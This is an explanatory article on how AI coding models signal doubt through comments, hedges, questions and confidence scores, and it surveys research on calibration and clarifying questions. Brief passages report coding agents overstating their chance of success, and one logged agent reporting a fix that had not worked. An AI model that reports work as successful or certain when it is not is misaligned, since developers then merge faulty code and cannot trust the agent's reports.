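# Uncertainty Markers in AI-Generated Code: Hedges, Comments and What Developers Do With Them

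## What is an uncertainty marker in generated software?

An uncertainty marker is any visible sign that a piece of generated code, or a claim about it, may be wrong or rests on an unconfirmed assumption. It can be a few words in a comment, a sentence in a chat window, a question, a percentage or a coloured underline. The code comes from large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and source code. Developers use them to complete single lines, write whole functions from English descriptions, and run coding agents, which read files, edit code and execute commands over many steps. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) cites figures from Google that put the share of company code involving AI at 3% in 2022 and 30% by 2025. The person reading a marker usually has to decide whether to keep the code and cannot check every line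 with equal care.

### Why fluent code is no guide

A language model writes code the same way it writes prose, one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the request and the text so far, and the software around it picks one, often the most probable. These probabilities do not appear in the finished file, and the code has the same neat layout and sensible names whether the model gave almost all the probability to one token or spread it across several.

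Readers can usually understand prose despite a small mistake, but a small mistake in code can break the program. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) calls this token fragility. One flipped operator, off-by-one index or misspelled function name can crash a program or, worse for the developer, make it return a wrong answer without an error. Gros and Devanbu give an example in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote a function to rotate the digits of a number. The function looked plausible, but one token, a ">=" on the third line, needed fixing. Hidden test cases exposed the fault, but a developer without them would have had only the code to judge by.

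A small case shows the difficulty. Suppose a user asks for a function that turns the text in a column into dates, gives "03/04/2026" as a sample, and does not say whether the day or the month comes first. In the programming language Python, an ordinary answer looks like this:

```python
from datetime import datetime

def parse_date(text):
    return datetime.strptime(text, "%d/%m/%Y")
```

The pattern in quotation marks puts the day first, so the function returns 3 April 2026. If the column came from an American system, the correct date is 4 March. If all 365 dates in 2026 were written month first, the function would misread 132 of them without raising an error. It would read 12 correctly because the day and month are the same number, as in 03/03, and stop with an error on the other 221, where the day is above 12. A developer who tested it on a few dates from early in the month would see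 no error.

### Four sources of doubt

The doubt about the order of day and month is a doubt about the request, which can be read two ways, and programming skill can't settle which one the user meant. *CONTRA* (2026), a work on clarifying questions, describes how an agent may silently adopt one plausible reading and write code that is correct under that reading but isn't what the user wanted. Gros and Devanbu avoid the word "buggy" partly for this reason and ask whether code matches the user's intent. How much an unclear request matters depends on the size of the job. A wrong date order can be fixed by changing two letters, provided that someone notices it. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that the damage stays local in a single function, while in a project that an agent builds from nothing, a missing requirement can affect the architecture, the public interfaces and the dependencies.

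Doubt can also be about a library, which is ready-made code that a program calls. In the pattern above, "%m" stands for the month and "%M" for the minute. If the pattern used "%M" instead of "%m", the function would still run, but it would turn "03/04/2026" into 3 January 2026 at four minutes past midnight. Similar doubt arises when a library's conventions have changed between versions and the model's training text contains both the old and new ones. Checking the documentation or running a quick test can settle such questions without involving the user.

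A function may also call every library correctly and still have faulty logic. Suppose the model writes a version that parses dates as day first and, on an error, falls back on month first. In a column of American dates, it reads 04/25/2026 correctly but turns 04/05/2026 into 4 May instead of 5 April. The fallback also removes the errors that would have exposed the mistake. *Code Is More Than Text* describes an intent-code gap between a program's plan and its implementation. It reports that Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, solved 54% of the short Python problems in the MBPP benchmark unaided and 98% when given a correct outline of the solution. A correct outline gives away much of the answer, though, so this difference probably overstates how many failures come from planning alone.

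Finally, the code may never have run, which is a question of fact more than judgement. Running it exposes a misspelled name at once and, with well-chosen inputs, many errors in logic. But running it doesn't show whether the request meant the day or the month to come first in a date. A model that has chosen day first will most likely write a test that expects 3 April, and the test will pass. *Code Is More Than Text* uses model-written tests as one measure of uncertainty, but acknowledges that they can be wrong, favour easy cases or miss edge conditions. So an agent's report that all tests pass removes some doubts about the code but doesn't resolve an ambiguity in the request.

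### Where the doubt can appear

Inside the file, an uncertainty marker can appear in an inline comment or a documentation string. An inline comment is text for people to read, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. A documentation string is a description at the start of a function, and many editors display it to anyone who calls that function from elsewhere. Both stay in the file with the code until somebody edits them.

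Other markers appear in the prose around the code. Normally, only the person who typed the request sees a chat reply. A coding agent's final report, which summarizes a long task, goes to whoever assigned the task. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others review before it becomes part of a project. Reviewers can see a doubt written in its description, but the doubt won't appear in the file when a maintainer opens it a year later.

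A model can ask a clarifying question before it writes any code. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) requires the model to either output code or ask one question. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests current agents such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It has each agent finish its clarification before delivering software, and scores the two separately. Questions take up the user's time, and *CONTRA* notes that agents may ask for information already in the request. Its comparison allows each method five questions.

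An uncertainty marker can also be a number. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) had models report a confidence score for each program they wrote. This is verbalized confidence, a model's own statement of how likely its output is to be right. The prompt for writing the programs asked for Python code and no explanation, which left comments as the only place for a hedge. With uncertainty highlighting, the editor colours or underlines the parts of the code that score as doubtful on some measure. Gros and Devanbu work towards this by estimating confidence for single lines and tokens, so that developers can focus their review on the places most likely to need a change.

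The doubt about the date column could take any of these forms:

| Form | What the developer sees | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Specific comment | `# Assumes day first, so 03/04/2026 is 3 April. The request gave no order.` | Check one fact with whoever supplies the dates, and swap two letters if the assumption fails |
| Vague comment | `# Should handle most formats` | Reread or test the whole function, or ignore the comment |
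| Chat sentence | "I took the day as coming first, because your request did not give an order." | Correct the assumption at once, or copy it into the file for later readers |
| Clarifying question | "Does 03/04/2026 mean 3 April or 4 March?" | Settle the matter before the code exists |
| Highlight | An underline beneath `"%d/%m/%Y"` | Go straight to the line, then work out the reason alone |

The vague comment is the weakest of these because it lacks detail and a reader cannot tell whether the writer had any doubt. Efstathiou and Spinellis (2018) observe in *Code Review Comments* that "should" is one of the verbs that express necessity or likelihood, so "Should handle most formats" may be a requirement (the function is supposed to do this) or a guess (it probably does).

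The highlight has a different weakness because it is computed from token probabilities. It would appear under the date pattern only if the model's probabilities were split between day first and month first. If the training text mostly used one convention, the model could write that convention with high probability even though the user's meaning was still unclear. The highlight is therefore better suited to flagging a doubtful library call than an ambiguous request that the model has resolved with high probability.

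The same information may have different effects depending on how it is presented. Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *From Delays to Densities*, gave online participants uncertain temperature forecasts as text, charts or speech. Text and charts led to the most rational decisions, but people who read text were less confident in their decisions. Speech earned the most trust, despite sometimes leading to risky choices. Because the study used weather forecasts, it offers no direct evidence about comments and underlines in a code editor.

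### Doubt, politeness and softened criticism

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "might", "probably" or "I have not tested this", that withholds full commitment to a statement, a definition that *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) takes from the linguist Hyland. In *Hedging in discourse*, the philosopher van Elswyk explains that a plain statement signals that the speaker knows it to be true, and a hedge suspends that signal. "I don't know, but the plant wilted" sounds like a contradiction, but adding "I think" before "the plant wilted" removes it. Likewise, "How do you know?" is a fair reply to the plain statement but an odd one to the hedged version. Van Elswyk is writing about human conversation, but developers probably bring the same habits to code comments. The comment `# Dates are day first` reads as established fact, so if the model merely picked that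 order, the comment is worse than no comment at all.

Whether a phrase is a hedge depends on its context as well as its words. On van Elswyk's account, "the plant might have wilted" is a hedge in reply to "Which plant wilted?" but a full answer to "Might the plant have wilted?" Programmers often write the second kind. Comments such as `# May return None` or `# The file might be empty` describe, with complete commitment, what can happen when the program runs, so anyone who counts doubts by searching for "may" and "might" will count these too. Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024), in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, likewise hold that a search for fixed strings cannot identify hedges accurately. On their transcripts of people retelling a cartoon, GPT-4o with three worked examples scored 0.71, where 1 means no missed hedges and no false alarms. A much smaller model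 they trained on the transcripts scored 0.91.

Some hedges make the content of a claim less precise, while others weaken the speaker's commitment to it. Raphalen, Clavel and Cassell (2023), in *You might think about slightly revising the title*, call the first kind propositional, as in "you are kind of wrong", and the second relational, as in "I think that you are wrong", which presents the claim as the speaker's own view. In code, "handles most formats" is a propositional hedge and "I think the day comes first" is a relational one. Paige and colleagues describe another type, which attributes the claim to someone else. A software example would be "According to the ticket, the day comes first", which is helpful because it gives the developer a place to check.

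People also hedge when they have no doubt. Raphalen and colleagues studied teenagers tutoring each other in algebra, where a tutor could soften a correction to spare the other person embarrassment. *Talk it up or play it down?* (2016) examines American economic policy meetings in which one official appears to soften his wording, either to make his points more acceptable or to show respect while contradicting the higher-ranking Chair.

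Hedge words were a poor sign of doubt in one study of human code review. In *Confusion Detection in Code Reviews*, Ebert, Castor and colleagues sampled 800 remarks containing hedge words from reviews of the Android project up to November 2016. Half were general remarks, and half were attached to particular lines in the review tool rather than written as comments in the source file. Four raters judged that only 18% of the general remarks and 21% of the line-specific ones expressed confusion, which the researchers defined to include doubt and missing knowledge. The share was low partly because the raters were told to exclude polite suggestions such as "Maybe add checker tests", and their agreement was only moderate.

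A question mark is not a much better sign of uncertainty. *Communicative Intention in Code Review Questions* classified 499 questions from Android code reviews and found that fewer than half sought information. In *Interrogative Comments Posed by Review Comment Generators*, Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh (2025) compared human and automatic reviewers on another project, Gerrit. Humans used 63% of their questions to make suggestions, and about 9% were rhetorical. Between 57% and 84% of the automatic reviewers' questions, depending on the system, were requests for more context, but these systems, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, are now old.

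A hedge in AI-written prose may also be a form of politeness. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) scores language models' conversational replies and awards up to four points for hedging, as a sign of openness to the other person's view. Its scoring guide excludes filler that puts no real limit on certainty. If developers reward this style when training chat models, some of the hedges in a reply about code will reflect the style rather than doubt about any particular line of the program.

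Only some comments that begin with TODO or FIXME are uncertainty markers. Programmers use the term "self-admitted technical debt" for code that a comment describes as incomplete, poor or unchecked. `# TODO: support dates with month names` identifies a definite gap in what the function does, as does a placeholder that stops the program with a "not implemented" error. Neither gives any reason to distrust the existing code. `# TODO: confirm that the day comes first` is an uncertainty marker, because the finished part of the function depends on the unconfirmed assumption. A count of TODO comments therefore includes both unfinished work and doubt.

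### Calibration, acceptance and overreliance

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of outputs that prove correct. Gros and Devanbu explain it with rain: over all the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance, it should rain on about 30%. A calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. If it rains on 95% of days in a rainforest, a forecaster who says 95% every day is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be dry. Similarly, about 90% of the programs to which a model gives 90% confidence should work, and failures should be concentrated among programs with lower scores. Calibration is harder to judge for words than for numbers, because "probably" has no fixed percentage. It also depends on what counts as correct. Gros and Devanbu use hidden test cases to define what the user wanted, which is sensible for measurement, but it means the day-first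 function is judged either right or wrong even though the request left the order open.

Acceptance means a developer keeps generated code. Researchers measure it by clicks in the editor, how closely the submitted code resembles the generated version, whether the code survives in the file, or whether a pull request gets merged. These measures can give different results. A developer may click to accept the date function and rewrite its pattern a minute later, which counts as full acceptance when measured by clicks but only partial acceptance when measured by resemblance.

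Overreliance means accepting a wrong output. A developer who merges the day-first function into a system full of American dates has over-relied on it, whether or not there is a comment above the line. Markers can also lead people into the opposite error. Someone who reads "should handle most formats" above a correct function may discard it, or spend an hour testing it when they could have settled the matter by asking the supplier of the dates one question.

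## How does a model's uncertainty become a comment or a sentence?

A language model writes "probably" when that word is a likely next token; it has no built-in step that turns a low token probability into a hedge. The model's uncertainty about a date pattern two lines earlier may influence the choice of "probably", since the same network produces both, but nothing guarantees that it will. Researchers have tried several ways to make this connection more reliable, from adding a line to the prompt to training the model further.

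### Hedges learned from human text

Without special instructions, a model hedges much as people do in its training text. Public source code contains many comments in which programmers admit doubt, so a model can write `# not sure this is needed` where people tend to write it. Programmers probably leave such comments more often beside awkward code, such as time zone conversions. A learned hedge may therefore reflect what people find hard, which can differ from how likely the model is to be wrong.

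Comments on AI-generated code may now also be part of that training text. *Where Is Self-admitted Code Generated by Large Language Models on GitHub?* (2024) examined comments that developers wrote to label code from ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. On average, 11% of the comments said that the code needed more testing, review or changes, or that someone had already tested it. Most only said where the code came from. Because people wrote these comments, the figure does not measure how often models express doubt.

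Later training can also suppress hedges. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on general questions and found that they often didn't hedge when not asked to express uncertainty. Their answers sounded almost fully certain even when repeated attempts at the same question disagreed. Tulu 3 models, which are built on Llama 3.1, were often less likely to hedge than Llama 3.1 itself, which suggests that the added training made a difference. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the experiment looked at prose answers, not code comments.

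### Asking for doubt in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to hedge when it is unsure. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared plain questions with the same questions plus this instruction. They used a small model trained on human ratings of hedging phrases to convert the hedges in each answer to a confidence score, then measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the gap fell from 0.48 to 0.34 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.30 to 0.19 for the open model Qwen3-235B. For another open model, gpt-oss-120b, it fell only from 0.66 to 0.63.

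MetaFaith is a more elaborate prompting method, and it has a different aim. Liu and colleagues wanted a model's words to match its own uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right. They call this faithfulness. To measure it, they split an answer into separate claims and estimate two numbers for each. Decisiveness is how certain the wording sounds, as scored by another language model. Intrinsic confidence is the share of 20 further answers from the same model that support the claim. The score for an answer with N claims is:

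faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × the sum over all claims of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose an answer about the date function makes two unhedged claims, that the function returns a date and that the day comes first. If all 20 further answers support the first claim and 12 support the second, the gaps are 0 and 0.4, and the answer scores 0.8. Hedging the second claim would raise the score. But if all 20 answers put the day first, the unhedged claim is perfectly faithful, even if the column came from an American system that puts the month first. The score therefore can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently.

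MetaFaith works in three steps:

1. A "master" prompt asks a strong language model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the experiments, to write an instruction for another model. The most successful kind describes the other model as very good at judging what it knows and gives examples of uncertainty language.
2. The user places this instruction in the system prompt, text that the model receives before the conversation begins.
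3. The user asks the question, along with a short request to express uncertainty, and the model answers once.

The method needs no access to the model's weights or token probabilities. To compare models, Liu and colleagues gave each level of intrinsic confidence equal weight when averaging faithfulness, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. When the 16 models were not asked to express uncertainty, they averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. MetaFaith raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with no request and up to 0.24 compared with a simple request. Human judges preferred its answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

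MetaFaith's descriptions of self-knowledge may matter less than its name suggests. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with the simple request and 0.75 with MetaFaith. With the hedging advice but not the descriptions, it scored 0.68 or 0.69. Across the four models in this test, the hedging advice alone produced about half to four-fifths of the improvement.

The ten datasets covered factual questions, mathematics, science and similar tasks, with answers of at most 250 tokens. None of the tasks involved writing code. A developer could add a MetaFaith instruction to a coding model's prompt, but the published scores can't be used to predict how it would affect the model's comments.

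### Before the code or after it

Anyone who asks a model for uncertainty comments also has to decide when it should write them. A model normally writes a file from top to bottom, so it writes a comment above a function before the function itself. A comment there such as "this may fail on empty input" is a prediction about code that does not exist yet. The model computes every later token from text that includes the comment, so the comment can change the code it describes.

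Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, measured how strong this effect can be. They had three stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7, solve programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and write comments at the top of each solution. They then gave only those comments to four small, weaker models, including Qwen3-8B, as the start of their answers and let them write the code. When the comments came from a solution that passed the tests, the weaker models' first-attempt success rate rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points. Comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points, slightly more than random text of the same length did. The small models evidently followed the comments, including the irrelevant ones.

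A single error in the comments removed their benefit. The researchers changed either the algorithm's name or one key step in each correct block of comments and kept the length and tone the same. Qwen3-8B solved 54% of these problems without outside comments, 71% with correct comments and 48% with the altered ones.

When Pan and colleagues reworded correct comments in a hedged style, the benefit of the comments remained. It shrank only when the comments lost specific information about the task. This suggests that asking for hedges will not make the code worse, but a hedge also may not make the model any more careful. After `# Probably day first`, a model may well write the same day-first pattern as it would after `# Day first`. The experiment hedged only correct comments, so it does not show what happens after a hedged mistake.

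A comment written after the code can describe what is there. If the model has run the code, the comment can also report a result, as in "passes on the three sample dates; not tried on other formats". A comment's position at the top of a function does not show whether it was written before or after the code, because a coding agent can go back and edit the file, and a model that reasons at length before answering may have drafted the code before writing its first visible comment. A reader of the finished file cannot tell whether "untested" is still true or was true only when the model wrote it.

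Teams can make such requests permanent with a project instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, which a coding agent loads before it starts a task. A line in the file might read "After running the tests, list every assumption that the request did not settle." None of the prompting experiments described here used an instruction file or checked a list of assumptions against the gaps in a request. A fair test would need clear requests as well as ambiguous ones, since an agent that lists five assumptions every time would catch most real gaps but make them hard to find among the unnecessary entries.

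The nearest evidence comes from another part of *Talking to Itself While Coding*, in which 14 models wrote their own comments under ten prompts. The models followed instructions about the number and style of comments, but the best prompt recovered only about 24% of the benefit that comments from a stronger model had brought, and the same instruction could help one model and harm another. An instruction file can probably produce comments that look like admissions of doubt, but the experiment doesn't show whether those comments would fall on the doubtful lines, because it measured only whether the code worked.

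### A second pass over the work

Another option is to let the model finish, then ask it or a second copy of it to review the result. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tried this with coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks usually require changes to several files. They used GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. For each task, an agent built on the same model gave a percentage chance of success before the work began, at three points along the way, and after seeing the finished change. These are verbalized confidence scores, so the results don't carry over directly to hedged comments.

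The estimates depended heavily on when the researchers asked. A quarter of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5 put the chance of success at 58% on average. Three-quarters of the way through, its average estimate had fallen to 17%. Reviewers of the finished changes put the chance at 61%, and the true success rate was 27%. The model's confidence fell by an average of 46 points on tasks that succeeded and 38 points on tasks that failed, so a comment written halfway through might have expressed doubt regardless of the outcome.

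Seeing finished code seems to have reassured the reviewers. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before any code existed, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because it would have to know the exact name of a Chromium setting without looking it up. The reviewer saw a plausible change and estimated 82%, but the change failed. An assumption comment written before the code could have recorded the doubt about the name, which was missing from the later review.

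Reviewers became more cautious when Kaddour and colleagues told them to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. In the Open Library project, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it noticed that a later part of the program would still leave the new field out. That finding would make a useful comment, because a developer would know where the problem is and why. The bug hunt cost $0.52 per task, against $0.23 for the ordinary review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates by about the same amount on good and bad changes, so the model got no better at telling them apart.

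The reviewers could read files but could not run anything, and they saw no test results. The study therefore leaves out the main advantage of a comment written afterwards, which is that it can report what happened when the code ran.

Revision also has mixed results in prose. Liu and colleagues prompted five models to answer three sets of factual questions and then revise how certain their answers sounded. Compared with simply asking the models to express uncertainty, this made two more faithful, left one unchanged and made two slightly less faithful.

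### R-U-SURE: sampling what the developer might want

A tool can also estimate a model's uncertainty without asking the model about it. Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023), in *R-U-SURE?*, developed an early method of this kind for code completion. Their system has a model complete the same unfinished file 31 times and treats each completion as something the developer might have wanted to write. It shows the developer the completion to which the model gave the highest probability, and uses all 31 to decide which parts to mark "UNSURE".

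The decision rests on expected utility, the average benefit of a marking over all the possible intentions. In a simple version of the scoring, with the values from a worked example in the paper, an unmarked token earns 1 point if the developer keeps it and loses 1 if the developer deletes it. A marked token earns only 0.7 if kept, since the developer spent time checking it, but loses only 0.3 if deleted, since the mark made the mistake easier to fix. If p is the share of completions that keep the token, the two choices are worth:

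unmarked: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

marked: 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3

Marking is better whenever p is below 0.7. Suppose 19 of the 31 completions of the date function put the day first and 12 put the month first. If the pattern counts as one token, p is 0.61. Marking it is worth 0.31 and leaving it unmarked is worth 0.23, so the system marks it. If 28 of the 31 had put the day first, the system would have left it unmarked.

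The full system adds a penalty each time an edit begins, so that it marks a few coherent regions instead of scattered tokens, and it can require each region to match a complete expression. A completion of N tokens can be marked in 2^N ways, too many to try one by one, so the system builds a graph of the possible edits for each of the 31 completions and adjusts the scores until all the graphs give the same set of marks. If they never do, it makes the remaining choices one at a time.

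Sampling several completions reveals some uncertainty that token probabilities miss. A model may assign similar probabilities to "%d" and "%m" at the start of a date pattern, but once it has written "%d/", the next part, "%m", is almost certain. A threshold on token probability would flag the first part but not the second, although a developer who wants the month first has to change both. Comparing whole completions shows that the two parts change together.

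Johnson and colleagues tested the system on 45,000 completion tasks made from existing Java, JavaScript, C++ and Python files. They counted a mark as right if it fell on code that differed from the original file. On a scale where 100 means no missed edits and no false alarms, the system scored 72, compared with 61 to 64 for marks based on single-token probabilities. No developers took part, and the model had 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The system took between one second and a minute to mark a completion. It also relies on the samples fairly representing what developers want, so it would miss a doubtful convention that the model always follows.

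Later work has widened the choice of estimates. Gros and Devanbu's study of confidence for single lines and tokens compares estimates from the model's internal states, agreement among several samples, and the model's own reflection on its output. All of these lead to a number or a highlight. To produce a comment, a tool would also have to compare the competing completions and name the difference, for example "12 of 31 versions put the month first".

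### Translating a number into a phrase

A tool's numerical confidence still has to be put into words that readers will understand in roughly the same way. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) store hedges in a kind of dictionary that pairs each phrase with a distribution of the confidence readers perceive in it. "Probably" might suggest 60% to one reader and 80% to another, and the distribution records both the average and the spread.

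To build the dictionary, the researchers collected hedges from three commercial language models and had another model insert each one into a range of statements. Three small language models, standing in for human readers, then rated how confident each statement sounded. The researchers fitted a beta distribution to the ratings for each hedge. This is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, alpha and beta, and a mean of alpha / (alpha + beta). The larger alpha + beta is, the more closely the ratings agree.

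A new answer then goes through four steps:

1. The system estimates confidence in the answer. In the most successful version, the model answers 20 times, and the system groups the answers by meaning. If 12 fall into the largest group, alpha is 12 and beta is 8, so the average is 0.6.
2. It corrects the average, using a curve fitted to earlier answers whose correctness is known. If such answers were right only 45% of the time, the average might fall to 0.45. The sum stays at 20, which gives an alpha of 9 and a beta of 11.
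3. It finds the 30 phrases whose average perceived confidence is closest and keeps the five whose whole distributions match best.
4. It passes the five phrases and the original answer to a language model, which rewrites the answer with suitable hedges.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method with five open models on three sets of general questions, MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA. With the 20-answer estimate, the gap between the confidence the answers conveyed and their accuracy fell by 50%, 59% and 45% respectively. They also report faithfulness divergence, which is different from faithfulness in MetaFaith. It measures how far a reader would have to revise the conveyed confidence on learning whether the answer was right, and it gives more weight to confident misjudgements. It fell by 22%, 66% and 66%.

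The dictionary seems to help, because the wording followed the estimate less closely when the researchers removed the dictionary and gave the rewriting model the distribution directly. The main reservation is that small language models supplied the readers' judgements in both the dictionary and the evaluation, although the researchers compared the models' ratings with human ones.

The method has no published test on code. Two programs can look different and do the same thing, so a system adapted to code would have to group programs by behaviour, perhaps by running them on the same inputs. The rewriting model would also need to change only the comments. Even then, the comment could be as vague as `# Quite likely correct`, and a developer reading it would not know to check the order of day and month.

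### Training a model to report its own uncertainty

The most demanding route is to change the model itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) builds on MetaFaith, which has the same lead author. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, a rule assigns each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. In this paper, the model attaches a confidence score to every sentence, and the reward mainly encourages scores that are close to the consistency of the model's repeated answers. Other parts of the reward protect accuracy and format.

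The new element is a second judgement. After answering, the model predicts what share of its confidence scores are faithful. The training program compares this prediction, P, with the measured share, G:

Z = 1 − (P − G)²

The program multiplies the faithfulness part of an answer's advantage by 1 + Z, but only if the answer is more faithful than its group's average. If the model predicts the answer's faithfulness exactly, Z is 1 and the weight doubles. If the model predicts 0.9 and the measured share is 0.5, Z is 0.84 and the multiplier is 1.84, so a fairly large misjudgement gives only 8% less weight than an exact prediction.

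The model also rates how well its words match its confidence, and the program draws half of its training examples from the highest ratings and half from the lowest. Once the model has been trained on 2,000 factual questions, a separate language model turns the numerical scores into hedges. Because this step is separate, a user can ask for a different style without retraining the first model.

The table shows average faithfulness across ten datasets, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Liu and colleagues revised the scale for this study, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones for MetaFaith.

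| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Reinforcement learning without the second judgement | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With the second judgement, numerical scores | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With the second judgement, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The second judgement made a large difference for Qwen3-8B and a modest one for Llama. Both small models also scored higher than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) with MetaFaith prompts, though GPT-5 and Gemini had no training for the task. Human judges preferred the new hedges to those from an earlier training method about 96% of the time for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

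A higher faithfulness score does not mean that confidence tracks correctness. For Llama, the consistency of the answers matched their accuracy better with ordinary reinforcement learning (an error of 0.20) than with the version that added the second judgement (0.26).

The results cover mathematics and hallucination detection but not code generation. Sentences are also easier to judge than lines of code, because a sentence in a factual answer can often be true or false by itself, whereas the date pattern is right or wrong only for the column it has to read. A version for code could reward stated confidence that matches the results of hidden tests, but those tests would have to include dates on which the two orders give different answers.

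## How often do coding models state uncertainty unasked?

Developers who use a coding agent with its default settings get the habits its maker trained into it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic writes that it trains its model Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and recommends that other companies train models to recognize their own uncertainty and raise problems with people unprompted. The recommendation doesn't mention comments in code, so an agent could follow it by asking questions and still write files without any hedges.

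### Questions in real coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects logs of almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents, with more than 229,000 user prompts. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Developers opted in by installing Entire, an open-source tool that saves the conversation alongside the code, and by working in public repositories, so the sample leaves out private company code. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The sample also misses some of the worst sessions, because a developer who abandons everything an agent wrote never commits the log.

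Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, where a turn runs from the user's prompt to the agent's reply. The rate hardly depended on who wrote the code. It was still about 3% in vibe coding sessions, the 41% of sessions in which agents wrote more than 99% of the committed lines. The rate varied more with the kind of request. Agents stopped to ask in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code created, restructured or connected to something else, but in 2.7% when the user wanted an explanation or tests.

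Users stepped in far more often, interrupting Claude Code in 4.5% of turns and pushing back after another 45.7%. The interruptions were counted from the logs. To identify pushback, a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, used each conversation to label the user's next prompt as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these. On 100 prompts that people had also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs 79% of the time on whether there was any pushback.

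The pushback category is also broad enough to include users who change their minds, so the 50% is not the share of turns in which an agent hid a doubt. Some of the logged exchanges do look like cases of hidden doubt, however. In one, the agent reported a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. In another, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite corrections and never checked its assumption about which setting mattered.

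### Why Anthropic counted more questions

Anthropic's own figures show Claude asking more often than this. The company analysed 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it, the reverse of the pattern in SWE-chat. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a summary by the software vendor Cosmic AI.

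The 16.4% figure covers only the hardest tasks, while the 3% figure is an average over all turns, many of them routine. If Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the hardest tasks, and did so "more than twice as often" as on the simplest, then it asked in less than 8.2% of turns on the simplest, possibly much less.

The two studies also seem to count different things. Baumann and colleagues illustrate a clarifying stop with a call to AskUserQuestion, a Claude Code tool that shows the user a set of options. A question typed as ordinary text at the end of a reply would probably not count. Anthropic had Claude read the context of each pause and group the reasons. These were the most common:

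| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the third reason is clearly uncertainty about what the user meant, although a choice between approaches can involve that too. An agent may ask for a password without being uncertain about the code. If Anthropic's count of clarifying questions includes all these stops, much of what it counts isn't uncertainty in the sense used here. The two studies' interruption rates, which are less open to differences in definition, are closer together. This suggests that different definitions of a question explain a fair part of the gap, though the studies also covered different users and months.

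Anthropic takes the rise in questions on harder tasks as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty. It cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before editing, may affect the result. Task length could also explain the rise. Complex tasks take more steps, so an agent that stopped at random every few hundred steps would also ask more often on them.

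### The claim that agents "rarely signal uncertainty"

Baumann and colleagues go beyond their count of questions and write that agents "rarely signal uncertainty". They cite their chart of clarifying stops, interruptions and pushback, and an appendix with the instructions Qwen3.5-9B followed when it labelled the users' prompts. Those instructions concern only what the user wrote. Neither the chart nor the appendix counts hedges in replies, final reports or comments. If Claude Code ended every date-parsing task with the sentence "I took the day as coming first, because your request did not give an order", the 3% figure would not change.

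The claim may still be true, but the published evidence supports only a narrower one, that Claude Code seldom stops to ask the user a question. The logs contain the agents' replies and edits, so hedges could be counted. The study also instructs a language model to rate each session's success from 0 to 100, and lists "surfacing uncertainty and offering the user choices" among the good signs. But the score combines that sign with many others, so it can't be separated out.

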